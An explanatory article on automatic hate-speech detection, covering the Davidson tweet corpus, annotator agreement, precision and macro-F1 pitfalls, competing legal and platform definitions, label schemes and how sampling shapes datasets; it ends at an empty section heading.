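# Separating hate speech from offensive language in automatic detection, and sentiment as a signal

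## The three-way task and the corpus most studies reuse

A toxicity detector is a program that assigns a class or score to a piece of text, usually a social media post or comment, according to how abusive it is. Platforms and researchers use detectors to find posts that need attention because users post more than people can read. Many detectors sort posts into three classes. Hate posts attack or demean people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion or an ethnic group ("people of that religion are too stupid to drive a bus"). Offensive posts are rude, profane or insulting but not hateful ("that bus driver is a bloody idiot"). All other posts are neutral ("the bus was late again"), a class that some datasets call "neither" or "normal". Hate and offensive posts are both considered abusive.

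Distinguishing hate speech from offensive language matters because the consequences differ. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) note in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* that Britain, Canada and France prohibit hate speech, and that a conviction can bring a large fine or prison. The First Amendment protects it in the United States, but Facebook and Twitter had adopted rules against attacking people for their race, gender or sexual orientation. A detector that treats ordinary swearing as hate accuses people of something serious and inflates estimates of how common hate is. It can also silence the targets of hate speech. In *Identifying Hate Speech in Social Media*, a programming tutorial, Schofield and Davidson warn that a detector that ignores author and audience may censor groups that reclaim the words used against them. The opposite mistake labels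 an attack on a minority as merely offensive, and a moderator who reviews posts labeled as hate first may never see it.

A list of forbidden words can't reliably identify hate speech, because a message's meaning can depend on its context. In *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*, Schmidt and Wiegand describe a message telling someone to put on a wig and lipstick. It looks harmless in isolation, but if it is sent to a boy on a website for teenagers, it is probably meant to mock his sexuality or gender identity.

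Researchers have also looked to sentiment as a signal. Polarity is a score for how negative or positive a text is, usually from -1 to +1. The simplest way to compute it is to look up each word's polarity value in a list called a sentiment lexicon and combine the values over the whole text. Schmidt and Wiegand think it safe to assume that hate speech is usually negative, and they describe several systems built on that assumption. Some first pick out the negative posts and look for hate speech only among those, while others give a classifier the number of positive and negative words in each comment. But negative polarity alone doesn't distinguish hate speech from the remark about the bus driver, which is also negative.

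### How the corpus came about

Most of the evidence on the three-way task comes from the tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, called the Davidson corpus here. They objected that earlier detectors had lumped hate speech and offensive language together, so nobody could tell how much hate speech the detectors were finding. They defined hate speech as language used to express hatred towards a targeted group, or intended to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult the group's members. The definition is not limited to threats and incitement, because that would exclude much of what people regard as hate speech. It does exclude offensive words used for other purposes, such as when African Americans use a form of the n-word among themselves, people quote rap lyrics, or teenagers use homophobic slurs while playing video games. Part of the definition depends on the writer's intention,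 which a stranger reading a single tweet has to guess.

The team took a list of words and phrases from Hatebase, a website where internet users record terms they consider hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms and found tweets from 33,458 users. They then downloaded those users' timelines, which held 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a term from the list. The share of each class in the corpus therefore applies only to tweets containing a listed term and can't be used to estimate how common hate speech was on Twitter.

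Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower then labelled the sample. They received the definition, a paragraph explaining it, and an instruction to consider the context as well as the words, since no word, however offensive, made a tweet hate speech by itself. At least three workers judged each tweet. The team kept the majority label and left a tweet unlabelled if no class had a majority. Davidson and colleagues report 24,802 labelled tweets, but the file in circulation is slightly smaller. TensorFlow's *hate speech offensive* catalogue page lists 24,783, along with the number of votes each class received. *HierSentNet* (Alve, Naznin and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact class counts, which the table shows beside the shares of unanimous votes from the 2017 paper.

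| Class | Tweets in the released file | Share of the file | Share of tweets with a unanimous vote for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,430 | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Offensive | 19,190 | 77.4% | 53% |
| Neutral | 4,163 | 16.8% | 11.8% |

Around 70% of the offensive and neutral labels were unanimous (last column), but only about a quarter of the hate labels were. For most of the tweets that later studies use as examples of hate, at least one of the three or so workers had chosen a different label.

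CrowdFlower supplied an agreement score of 92%. Raw agreement is a poor guide when one class dominates, because two people who assigned labels at random in the table's proportions would agree on about 63% of the tweets. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreements and can handle any number of annotators, missing judgments and ordered scales.

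Davidson and colleagues report neither measure, but their unanimity figures allow an estimate. About 66% of the votes were unanimous, and nearly all the rest split two to one. If every tweet had exactly three workers, any two workers would have agreed about 77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4. This estimate is crude because some tweets had more than three workers and the random-guessing rate comes from the final labels, not the individual votes. Still, it suggests that the labels are much less reliable than the 92% figure implies.

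### The classifier and its scores

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on these labels is simple by later standards. Its main input is the tweet's words, reduced to their stems and taken singly, in pairs and in threes, with more weight on terms that are frequent in the tweet but rare in the corpus. The team added sequences of parts of speech, sentiment scores from a lexicon designed for social media, two readability scores, counts of characters, words and syllables, and indicators for hashtags, mentions, retweets and links. They compared five types of model and chose logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They trained one such model per class and gave each tweet the label with the highest probability.

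Precision is the share of the posts a classifier assigns to a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the posts in the class that it finds. For hate, Davidson and colleagues report a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61. At those rates, the classifier would find about 870 of the 1,430 hate tweets in the released file and miss about 560. It would also wrongly flag some 1,100 other tweets as hate, so more than half of its hate labels would be wrong.

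F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are high. It works out to about 0.51 for the hate class. Davidson and colleagues report 0.90 for the classifier as a whole.

Both can be true because the overall score weights each class by its size, and three quarters of the tweets are offensive. The paper does not say this, but it follows from the arithmetic. Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, could not have exceeded 0.84 here even with perfect scores on the other two classes. Alve and colleagues trained a comparable logistic regression on the same corpus and obtained an F1 of 44.2% for hate, 93.1% for offensive and 86.2% for neutral, which gives a macro-F1 of 74.5%. Weighted by class size, the three scores average about 89%, which almost hides the low score for hate. Rizoiu, Wang and colleagues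 (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, chose macro-F1 so that the smaller classes would count equally in the final score.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that receive the right label, is an even worse guide. Schofield and Davidson built a model on the Davidson corpus whose only input was how often ten slurs and sexist terms occurred in a tweet. It reached 77.44% accuracy by labelling nearly every tweet offensive, but found only 0.91% of the hate tweets. Of their better models, one that used a wide vocabulary had an accuracy of 85.98% and found 49.51% of the hate tweets, while another had a higher accuracy of 88.23% but found only 27.62% of them.

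Studies still emphasize overall scores. *Beyond words*, which combines the language model RoBERTa-large with a decision-tree method, leads with 92.42% accuracy on the Davidson corpus. That is 15 points above what a program would get by answering "offensive" every time, but it doesn't show how well the model classified the 6% of tweets in the hate class. Zhang (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, found a significant gap between detectors' results on hate and on everything else across several Twitter datasets, and attributed this to hateful tweets lacking distinctive features.

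The 2017 figures may also be inflated, because the model may have been tested on tweets it was trained on. Davidson and colleagues held out 10% of the sample while comparing models, but then trained the final model on the entire dataset and used it to label every tweet. They do not say which of their scores come from held-out tweets. The results probably describe the final model, in which case the doubt applies to all of them: the overall 0.90, the precision and recall for hate, the table of true against predicted classes, and the error analysis based on that table.

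How much that helps depends on the model. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Nunes (2019), in *Stop PropagHate at SemEval-2019 Tasks 5 and 6*, found an extreme case when they tried to replicate a different detector, a neural network for racist and sexist tweets. A bug in its code carried the trained network over from one round of testing to the next, so only the first round used tweets it hadn't been trained on. Macro-F1 rose from 0.76 in that round to 0.92 by the ninth.

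For the Davidson corpus, the damage looks smaller. Rizoiu and colleagues re-ran the 2017 classifier ten times, each time training on 90% of the tweets and testing on the rest, and got an average macro-F1 of 75.78%. Alve and colleagues averaged over five random splits and report the hate class separately. The first row of the table is the 2017 result and the other rows are from Alve and colleagues, all on held-out tweets. "Weighted" means that training penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily.

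| Detector | Hate precision | Hate recall | Hate F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 classifier | 44% | 61% | 51% | not given |
| Logistic regression, unweighted | 54.7% | 26.6% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| Logistic regression, weighted | 40.9% | 48.5% | 44.2% | 74.5% |
| Linear support vector machine, weighted | 45.7% | 44.3% | 44.9% | 75.4% |
| Word list of 178 hate terms | 47.1% | 43.5% | 45.2% | not applicable |

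These models use somewhat different features from the 2017 classifier, so the gap between 51% and 44% does not measure the inflation exactly. A hate F1 of about 45% is probably still the safer estimate for such a model on new tweets from the same source. In the last row, flagging every tweet that contains a term from a word list does as well on hate as the trained models. The list is a shortened version of the Hatebase lexicon that Davidson and colleagues released with the corpus.

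### What the classifier gets wrong

Most of the errors that Davidson and colleagues describe stem from vocabulary, which fits that last row well. The model gave nearly 40% of the hate tweets a milder label. It also labeled about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the neutral ones as hate. Offensive tweets outnumber hate tweets by more than thirteen to one, so that 5% is about 960 tweets, more than the number of hate tweets the model correctly identified. The rate is still low, and Davidson and colleagues present it as a success.

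The classifier is more likely to label a tweet as hate speech if it contains racist or homophobic slurs, and the tweets with the highest predicted probability of hate tend to contain several. That label is often right, and Davidson and colleagues count even a tweet that uses a homophobic slur to criticise someone else's racism as hate speech. The label is wrong when the slurs are part of everyday speech or come from a song. Workers mostly associated the n-word ending in "-er" with hate speech, while the form ending in "-a" appears in both hate speech and offensive tweets.

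Alve and colleagues measured how this affects people who use the second form among themselves. Of the 1,944 tweets in the corpus that contain it, 1,742 are labeled offensive and 202 hate. That is about 10% hate, against 6% for the whole corpus, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. Their weighted logistic regression did this, flagging 9.0% of the non-hateful tweets with the word as hate, compared with 3.9% of those without it. The term is common in African-American English, so the extra false positives probably fall mostly on Black users. In their data and code repository, *hate speech and offensive language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues now direct readers to their later paper on racial bias in this dataset and others.

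The workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as merely offensive, so many of the tweets that the classifier correctly labelled offensive contain derogatory words for women. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this as a social bias in the labels. It fits poorly with their own definition, under which a tweet that demeans women as a group should count as hate. The scores in the tables above don't reflect the problem, because a classifier that repeats the workers' bias is marked correct.

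The model most completely misses hate speech that contains no slurs. A tweet such as "people from that country have no right to live here, send them all back" contains no listed slur and no swearing, and the classifier tends to label such tweets neutral. It also does worse on rarer kinds of hate, such as a tweet demanding that Chinese people be deported, than on anti-Black racism and homophobia, which make up most of its examples. The collection method makes this worse because every tweet entered the sample through a listed term, so a model can learn little from the corpus about hostility in ordinary words. Davidson and colleagues recommend looking for hateful training data that doesn't contain particular keywords.

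The model misclassifies neutral tweets for a related reason. Those it wrongly flags tend to mention race or sexuality, such as one praising a film for giving a lead role to an openly gay actor. Many other neutral tweets are in the corpus only because Hatebase lists words such as "bird" and "charlie", which also have harmless meanings, and these tweets cause few errors.

Some of the classifier's apparent errors are labelling mistakes by the workers. Among the tweets labelled hate that the model most confidently classified as offensive, one applies a sexist swear word to curiosity, and another calls for a boycott of a sports team because its name is a slur. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed these tweets and reacted to single words. They also found a few hateful tweets that the model classified correctly and the workers did not. They do not estimate how much of the 40%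 comes from labelling mistakes, but later researchers have relabelled some of the tweets. In the borderline cases, where the model scored offensive only slightly above hate, Davidson and colleagues mostly agreed with the workers. These tweets were real hate, directed at other users or at whole groups, but they lacked the terms the model had learned to associate with hate.

In the 2017 study, tweets with positive sentiment were more likely to end up in the neutral class. This suggests that sentiment helps separate abuse from everything else, but it is little evidence that sentiment helps separate hate from offence. As Rizoiu and colleagues point out, Davidson and colleagues never removed groups of features one at a time to see which mattered, so the sentiment scores may have helped with hate or had no effect. Alve and colleagues compared models with and without sentiment scores and found no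 significant change in hate F1 on these tweets, which they attribute to the two abusive classes being almost equally negative.

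## Deciding where offence ends and hate begins

Sentiment can help a classifier separate hate from offence only if the people labelling posts roughly agree on where the boundary lies. Lawmakers, platforms and researchers place it differently. They draw on five criteria: whether a post attacks a group, whether the group has a protected characteristic, whether the author means to demean, whether the post incites others or is likely to cause harm, and which words it contains.

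### Five criteria

The group criterion has the widest support. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) reports tentative agreement among researchers that hate speech attacks people for their group membership or identity. Definitions differ on attacks against one person. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts such an attack as hateful if it is based on a characteristic, such as gender or race, that the attacker thinks the person has. *THOS* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 8,282 tweets, uses a looser rule, under which promoting hatred towards any individual or group is enough.

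Attacks on beliefs are also hard to classify. Almohaimeed and colleagues count mocking someone's religion as hate speech, but not mocking their sports team. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads covers attacks on people but excludes most attacks on concepts and institutions. A joke about a religion could therefore be labelled hate in THOS but allowed on Facebook.

Meta's list of protected characteristics covers race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, religion, disability, serious disease, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation, but not political affiliation. HateDay, a dataset of 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, does include political affiliation. One of its examples of a hateful tweet, translated from German, is "Greens are vermin", and political hate makes up 66% of all the hate in its German sample. Much of it would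 presumably fall outside Meta's policy. Tonneau and colleagues also see a danger in including political hate, because unless moderators clearly separate it from political criticism, users will accuse them of bias and governments can misuse hate speech laws for censorship. Bäumler and colleagues oppose closed lists of groups altogether, because such lists tend to reflect one culture and new targets emerge over time.

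Bäumler and colleagues want definitions to refer to a post's content and form, because a text classifier can use nothing else, even though intent may matter most when judging the author morally. Meta does consider intent, but expects users to make it clear. They may repeat a slur to condemn it, but Meta may remove the post if their intention is unclear.

Likely harm is no easier to judge from a text. For example, Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but whether they leave depends on who they are. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) repeat a similar objection to the word "offensive": "Offensive for whom?"

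Vocabulary is easy to check, and it is often enough to decide whether a post is offensive. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), a set of 14,100 English tweets in which any profanity makes a tweet offensive. Vocabulary is a poor test for hate, because the errors of the 2017 classifier showed that relying on it both flags posts that aren't hateful and misses posts that are.

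### Four posts under five definitions

Canada sets a high legal threshold for hate speech. Its Criminal Code makes it an offence to incite hatred against an identifiable group in public where a breach of the peace is likely, or to wilfully promote such hatred outside private conversation. Bill C-9 (the Combatting Hate Act, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-9*) would add a definition of hatred. The Parliament of Canada's text of the bill as introduced in September 2025 called hatred an emotion "stronger than disdain or dislike". The third-reading text seems to set a higher bar, calling it "an emotion of an intense and extreme nature" that is clearly linked to detestation and vilification. In both versions, a statement does not promote hatred "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

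That clause fits poorly with the Davidson definition, which treats language intended to humiliate or insult a group's members as hate. Davidson and colleagues cite the legal stakes as a reason for a separate hate class, but a hate label in their corpus is not evidence that a tweet would break a law like Canada's.

Meta sets a lower threshold than the bill and divides violations into two tiers. Tier 1, the more severe, includes dehumanising comparisons, accusations of violent crime and slurs. Tier 2 includes insults, targeted swearing and calls to exclude people.

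The table applies the bill, Meta's policy and the definitions of three datasets to four invented posts. The verdicts are inferences from the published wording. OLID has no hate class, so its column shows whether each post is offensive and whom it targets.

| Post | Bill C-9 | Meta | Davidson corpus | HateDay | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a friend: "Happy birthday, you old bastard" | Not hatred | Allowed | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive, individual target |
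| To a stranger: "Learn to park, you stupid b****" | Not hatred | Removed if it attacks her for her sex | Usually offensive, arguably hate | Hate if based on her gender, otherwise offensive | Offensive, individual target |
| "People of that religion are perfectly nice, but they should all leave the country" | Probably not hatred | Removed as a call for exclusion | Hate if meant to demean | Hate if expulsion counts as an attack | Offensive with a group target, or not offensive |
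| "My boss called me a (racial slur) and everyone laughed" | Not hatred | Allowed if the intent to condemn is clear | Neutral or offensive | Neutral or offensive | Offensive, no target |

Nobody would call the birthday message hate, but the datasets class it as offensive. In OLID it gets the same labels as the insult to the stranger. None of the three definitions makes an exception for friends who swear at each other affectionately.

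Whether the insult to the stranger counts as hate depends on why the author chose that word. If it is just a strong way to complain about parking, the post is only offensive. If it expresses contempt for women, it attacks her as a member of a group, and both Davidson's wording and HateDay's allow the hate label. Davidson's annotators mostly treated such words as merely offensive. An OLID annotator doesn't have to decide this, because the labels record who the target is and not the reason for the attack.

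The call for expulsion causes the most disagreement. It contains no insults or swearing, and its calm tone makes it hard to show the extreme emotion that the Canadian bill requires. Meta explicitly lists calls for exclusion, but also wants to leave room for them in debates on immigration and religion. The verdict changes if the post is about migrants instead of a religion, because Meta protects migrants only from Tier 1 attacks and calls for exclusion are in Tier 2.

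The complaint about the boss mentions a slur without using it against anyone. HateDay's annotators seem to have made this distinction, since they labelled a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans" as neutral. OLID's rule on unacceptable words would still make the complaint offensive. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for advertisers forbids slurs in any context, even where ordinary users may quote them.

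### One word, several meanings

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner compared six public English datasets to find out whether labels with the same name mean the same thing. They represented each class by the average of its posts' word vectors, which places classes with similar vocabulary close together, and measured the distances between classes. They also ran the posts through Perspective.

- **Hateful.** Davidson's hate class lies close to the hate classes of two other datasets, but further from that of a fourth, which consists of racist and sexist tweets. Its posts also vary more among themselves than those of most other classes.
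- **Offensive.** Tweets that an Italian research campaign labelled misogynous lie close to Davidson's offensive class and further from his hate class. This fits the way his annotators treated sexist words.
- **Toxic.** In a set of Wikipedia comments, "toxic" is an umbrella term for insults, threats, obscenity and identity hate. Yet 317 obscene comments and 54 identity-hate comments in it lack the toxic label. "Aggression", the umbrella term in a set of Facebook posts, turned out to lie far from "toxic".
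- **Abusive.** Some researchers define this word by the speaker's intention to harm, and others use it for hate and offence together.

Word vectors capture topics as well as meanings, so some of these distances probably reflect where the posts came from and which groups the collectors searched for. But the distances are consistent with the results from Perspective, a classifier that did better on Davidson's hate class than on those of two other datasets. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that most of the public datasets are incompatible, and they ask researchers to stop inventing new names for existing concepts.

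Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, used annotators' behaviour to decide which labels to keep. They started with seven: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Five people judged each of 300 tweets and could choose several kinds of abuse at once. Another 10 to 20 people then judged each of the 88 tweets most clearly marked as inappropriate, and mostly disagreed about the kind of abuse.

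For each pair of labels, Founta and colleagues checked whether tweets with many votes for one also had many votes for the other. In the second round, the correlation between offensive and abusive was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hateful had no significant correlation with any other label. The team merged offensive, abusive and aggressive, kept hateful, and dropped cyberbullying. Annotators rarely chose cyberbullying, and it involves repeated behaviour that a single tweet can't show. Five people then judged each of the 300 tweets again with the four remaining labels, and at least four of them agreed on almost 70% of the tweets. The team then used the same labels for 80,000 tweets.

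The evidence for merging the "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" labels is uneven. The definitions shown to annotators described both offensive and abusive language as strongly impolite and profane, so some overlap was inevitable. The case for including "aggressive" is weaker, because its correlation with "abusive" fell from 0.20 in the first round to 0.01 in the second, although a rank-based measure still showed a link. Agreement also tends to rise when annotators have fewer options. Founta and colleagues note that annotators often chose "hateful" together with other labels, which suggests confusion, so a lack of correlation does not show that they could recognise hate reliably.

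The merged class kept the name "abusive", which here excludes hate. Combining this dataset with one where "abusive" includes hate would put two different categories under the same label. Founta's abusive class corresponds roughly to the offensive class in the Davidson corpus.

### Arranging the labels

Even with agreed definitions, a dataset's designers have to decide how the labels relate to each other. Davidson and HateDay use three exclusive classes, so each post gets one label. This is quick for annotators, and the class shares add up to 100%. But annotators have to choose between hate and offence when a post contains both.

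Almohaimeed and colleagues avoid that choice by asking separately whether the post promotes or incites hatred and whether it contains offensive words, by which they mean swear words. The two answers give four combinations.

| | With offensive words | Without offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,523 | 1,878 |
| Not hate | 933 | 3,948 |

About 55% of the hate posts contain no offensive language, so a detector that looked only for offensive words would miss them. Such words are still a useful signal, since 62% of the posts that contain them are hate, compared with 32% of the posts that don't.

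The exact figure of 55% depends on how Almohaimeed and colleagues built the dataset. They searched for names of countries, religions and ethnic groups combined with phrases such as "all of the", which favours generalisations over swearing. Five experts labelled the tweets and could skip unclear ones. The definition of hate was broad enough to include "They always lie" and a remark that African immigrants all have the same annoying accent. About 41% of the hate posts have an individual among their targets, and many of these might not count as hate under a definition that requires a group. The 55% can't be applied to Twitter as a whole, but it shows that hate without swearing is not rare.

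If annotators followed the definitions in a three-class scheme, all 3,401 hate posts would share one label that did not show which ones contained swearing. A classifier would then have to learn a single class from two quite different kinds of text. If annotators instead read the labels as a scale from neutral through offensive to hate, they may label a polite but hateful post neutral. An ordered scheme builds in this mistake because it treats hate as an extreme degree of offence and has no place for a post that is hateful but not rude.

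Stetsenko (2023), in *When a Language Question Is at Stake*, similarly separates wording from meaning. Fifteen volunteers sorted 300 Ukrainian tweets about the war with Russia into four categories, which combine offensive or neutral wording with offensive or neutral meaning. A polite threat and a friendly swear word therefore fall into different categories. The volunteers still disagreed a good deal. Kappa was only 0.38 when Stetsenko reduced the categories to offensive or neutral in meaning, so separating wording from meaning does not by itself make the judgments easy.

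Each added yes/no question can also double the number of possible answer combinations, so *N* questions give up to 2<sup>*N*</sup>. A classifier can treat each combination as a class, but many classes may then have only a few examples. The alternative is to train a separate classifier for each question, but Bäumler and colleagues point out that this ignores any relationship between the answers, such as the higher rate of hate among posts with swearing.

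OLID labels tweets in a hierarchy, so annotators answer each question only where it applies. They first decide whether a tweet is offensive. If it is, they decide whether it contains a targeted insult or threat, or only general profanity. For targeted tweets, they then record whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or event. Of the 14,100 tweets, 4,640 are offensive, and 4,089 of those are targeted. The targets are individuals in 2,507 cases, groups in 1,152 and something else in 430. Researchers can use as many levels of the hierarchy as they need, which may be why Fortuna and colleagues recommend hierarchical schemes.

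The weak point is the first question, whether a tweet is offensive, because annotators stop there if they answer no. If they understood "offensive" as THOS does, they would exclude 55% of the THOS hate posts before considering their targets. OLID's definition of offence includes veiled attacks, which should prevent this, but annotators still have to notice that a polite sentence is an attack before they can record whom it attacks.

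A post that OLID labels as an attack on a group is not necessarily hate either. Zampieri and colleagues say only that many such posts correspond to what people commonly call hate speech. Their groups include political ones, and one of their example tweets is just a question about what is wrong with "these idiots". *SOLID* (2020), the paper on a larger follow-up dataset, describes the same label outright as hate speech and no longer mentions political affiliation. A researcher who relied on that description would count insults to liberals and conservatives as hate, while missing racist or sexist attacks on individuals.

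Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, also use a series of questions, but never ask annotators whether a comment is hate speech. Annotators decide whether the comment's attitude is positive, negative or neutral, whom a negative attitude targets, and how the comment expresses it, for instance through an insult, a stereotype or a threat. If the comment makes a suggestion, they also say whether the suggestion calls for violence. The researchers infer hate speech from these answers when a comment is negative, targets a minority and contains a suggestion or a threat.

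They tested this on 15 comments from Maltese news sites. Twelve people answered the questions, and another twelve decided directly whether each comment was hate speech, using the definition in Malta's Criminal Code. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 with the questions and 0.54 without. With so few comments, a few different answers could explain much of the gap, and the direct group also had to interpret a law. Asking about attitude, which is close to asking about sentiment, also caused a problem. Some annotators felt tempted to mark a comment as negative because they disagreed with it.

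Researchers can also place posts on a graded scale instead of dividing them into classes. Assimakopoulos and colleagues borrow a four-point scale from the sociologist Anthony Cortese: unintentional discrimination, conscious discrimination, incitement to hatred and incitement to violence. Most hate speech laws seem to cover only the two kinds of incitement. A graded scale suits the subject because discrimination has no obvious boundary, and a court, a platform and a researcher can each choose a different threshold on the same data. People also tend to agree more about the extremes than about the middle, and a scale preserves that difference.

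The ranking depends on what the scale measures. On Cortese's scale, a polite call to expel a group ranks above an ordinary slur because it encourages society to exclude that group, though it would rank last on a scale of rudeness.

### Why keep three classes?

The main practical argument for three classes is that prosecutors and moderators have to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to bring a charge or remove a post. A hatefulness score of 2.7 doesn't settle either decision until someone picks a threshold. Davidson and colleagues add that merging hate with offence would wrongly treat many people as hate speakers. In their corpus, a merged class would contain 83% of the tweets. HateDay, a random sample, suggests that the problem is just as real outside collections built around slurs: offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones in every language and country studied, by ratios ranging from 2.5:1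 in French to 19:1 in Portuguese.

This is a strong argument against merging the two classes, but a weaker one for making annotators choose between them. Answers to separate yes/no questions about hate and offence can always be converted into three classes, with a post labelled hate if the hate answer is yes, offensive if only the offence answer is yes, and neutral otherwise. For THOS, this gives 3,401 hate posts, 933 offensive and 3,948 neutral. The three classes can't be converted back into the original answers, because a hate label alone doesn't show whether the post contained swearing.

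Moderators and the police also need more than three classes. As Bäumler and colleagues describe, a platform may respond with a warning, a deletion or a suspension, depending on severity. Reporting centres want to know which groups people attack most, and under German law one post can violate several criminal provisions.

Defenders of three classes can argue that Davidson's instructions already cover posts that are both offensive and hateful, since the middle option was "offensive but not hate speech". An annotator who followed them would label a profane attack on a minority as hate, without having to answer two questions for each of some 25,000 tweets. That may be enough for a moderation team that only needs to know which queue a post belongs in, even though the label doesn't record whether a hateful post is also offensive. This detail matters more when studying whether sentiment separates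 hate from offence, because swearing can lower a post's polarity whether or not the post is hateful.

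## Choosing the posts and asking people to label them

Hate speech is rare, so anyone who builds a dataset has to decide how to find enough of it. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) estimate that it makes up 1% or less of online communication. They used a model to pick out comments that looked hateful from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of about 50,000 comments. Other builders search for particular words or draw a large random sample. The share of posts in each class depends heavily on which method they choose.

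| Dataset | How the builders found posts | Hate | Offensive but not hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson corpus | Tweets containing a term from Hatebase | 5.8% | 77.4% |
| THOS | Tweets naming a country, religion or ethnic group, with phrases such as "all of the" | 41.1% | 11.3% |
| Measuring Hate Speech corpus | Mostly comments about identity groups that a model scored as hateful or supportive | Roughly 40% (estimate explained below) | No such class |
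| HateDay | Tweets drawn at random from a single day | 0.7% on average | 2.5 to 19 times the hate share |

### Searching for keywords

A keyword search returns posts in proportion to how often people use each term, whether or not they use it hatefully. Suppose the keyword list contains a rare ethnic slur that appears in 1,000 posts, 600 of them hateful, and a common sexist swear word that appears in 99,000 posts, 2,000 of them hateful. In a random sample of the matching posts, about 99% will contain the swear word and only about 2.6% will be hateful. Most of the rest will be everyday swearing, which annotators label offensive.

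Something like this probably happened in the Davidson corpus, which would explain why its offensive class is full of profanity and has few insults in ordinary words. One of the offensive tweets in HateDay reads "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", which has no swear word or slur, so a search for them would probably miss it. A classifier trained on tweets found by such a search may learn that offensive language means swearing. The swearing can also lower the average polarity of the offensive class, which affects any later study of sentiment.

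The choice of search terms affects the balance between hateful and merely offensive posts. The THOS team searched for generalisations about groups and found almost four times as many hate posts as merely offensive ones. Dataset builders can also collect posts from a site where they expect hate, but only 11.29% of the sentences in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) are hateful. The words most typical of those sentences are derogatory terms and references to the targeted groups, so a model trained on the dataset could learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate.

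### Enriching the sample with a model

Kennedy and colleagues avoided slur lists and hashtags because these reduce the variety of language in a dataset and give a model shortcuts to learn. They first had people label 4,000 comments, which they had chosen with the help of a dictionary of identity terms and the Perspective classifier. On these they trained two models, one to estimate whether a comment refers to an identity group and another to estimate how hateful it is. They then scored their pool of 54 million comments and sorted comments into five bins:

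- no reference to an identity group
- a reference to a group, with a low hate score (possibly supportive speech or a reply to hate)
- a reference to a group, with a moderate score (probably neutral)
- a reference to a group, with a high score
- a reference to a group, with a very high score (possibly violent hate)

They drew heavily from the low, high and very high bins and lightly from the other two. Every comment kept some chance of selection, which makes it possible to work back to the share of hate in the original pool. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of drawing comment *i*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for hate and 0 otherwise, the estimated share is

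Σ(*h<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ(1 / *p<sub>i</sub>*).

A comment with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two comments, and one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance counts as ten thousand. The method is sound but can be unstable. With those probabilities, one hateful comment from the bin that supposedly mentions no group would carry as much weight as 5,000 from the top bin. Builders also need to record the probabilities, or nobody can calculate the weights.

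The team aimed for equal numbers of comments at eight levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Five of the levels are hateful, so hate would have made up 62.5% of the corpus. The actual share is probably lower. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* treats a score above 0.5 as approximately hate speech. For comments targeting people of colour, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) gives a mean score of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 2.31. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 42% are above 0.5. The table uses this estimate, but the share for the whole corpus may differ.

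The corpus has no offensive class. Annotators who found no identity group in a comment skipped most of the detailed questions. An insult to a bus driver, for example, has a sentiment rating and a hate speech label but no rating for how insulting it is, so the corpus is better suited to comparing degrees of hate than to separating hate from other offensive language.

Enrichment can only favour hate that the model recognises. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger follow-up to HateDay, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found that the best classifier they tested for each language placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of its scores. Sampling only from that slice would raise the hate share about sixteenfold, from 0.29% to 4.5%, but would exclude the other half of the hate. It would also skew the sample. In the original HateDay data, Tonneau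 and colleagues found that hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores were more often ambiguous, and that attacks over politics or gender were usually overrepresented among them.

Enrichment also brings in offensive tweets, which is useful for a three-way dataset. In the follow-up, they made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets on average. A classifier most easily mistakes these tweets for hate, so they are valuable training examples as long as people label them carefully.

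### Drawing posts at random

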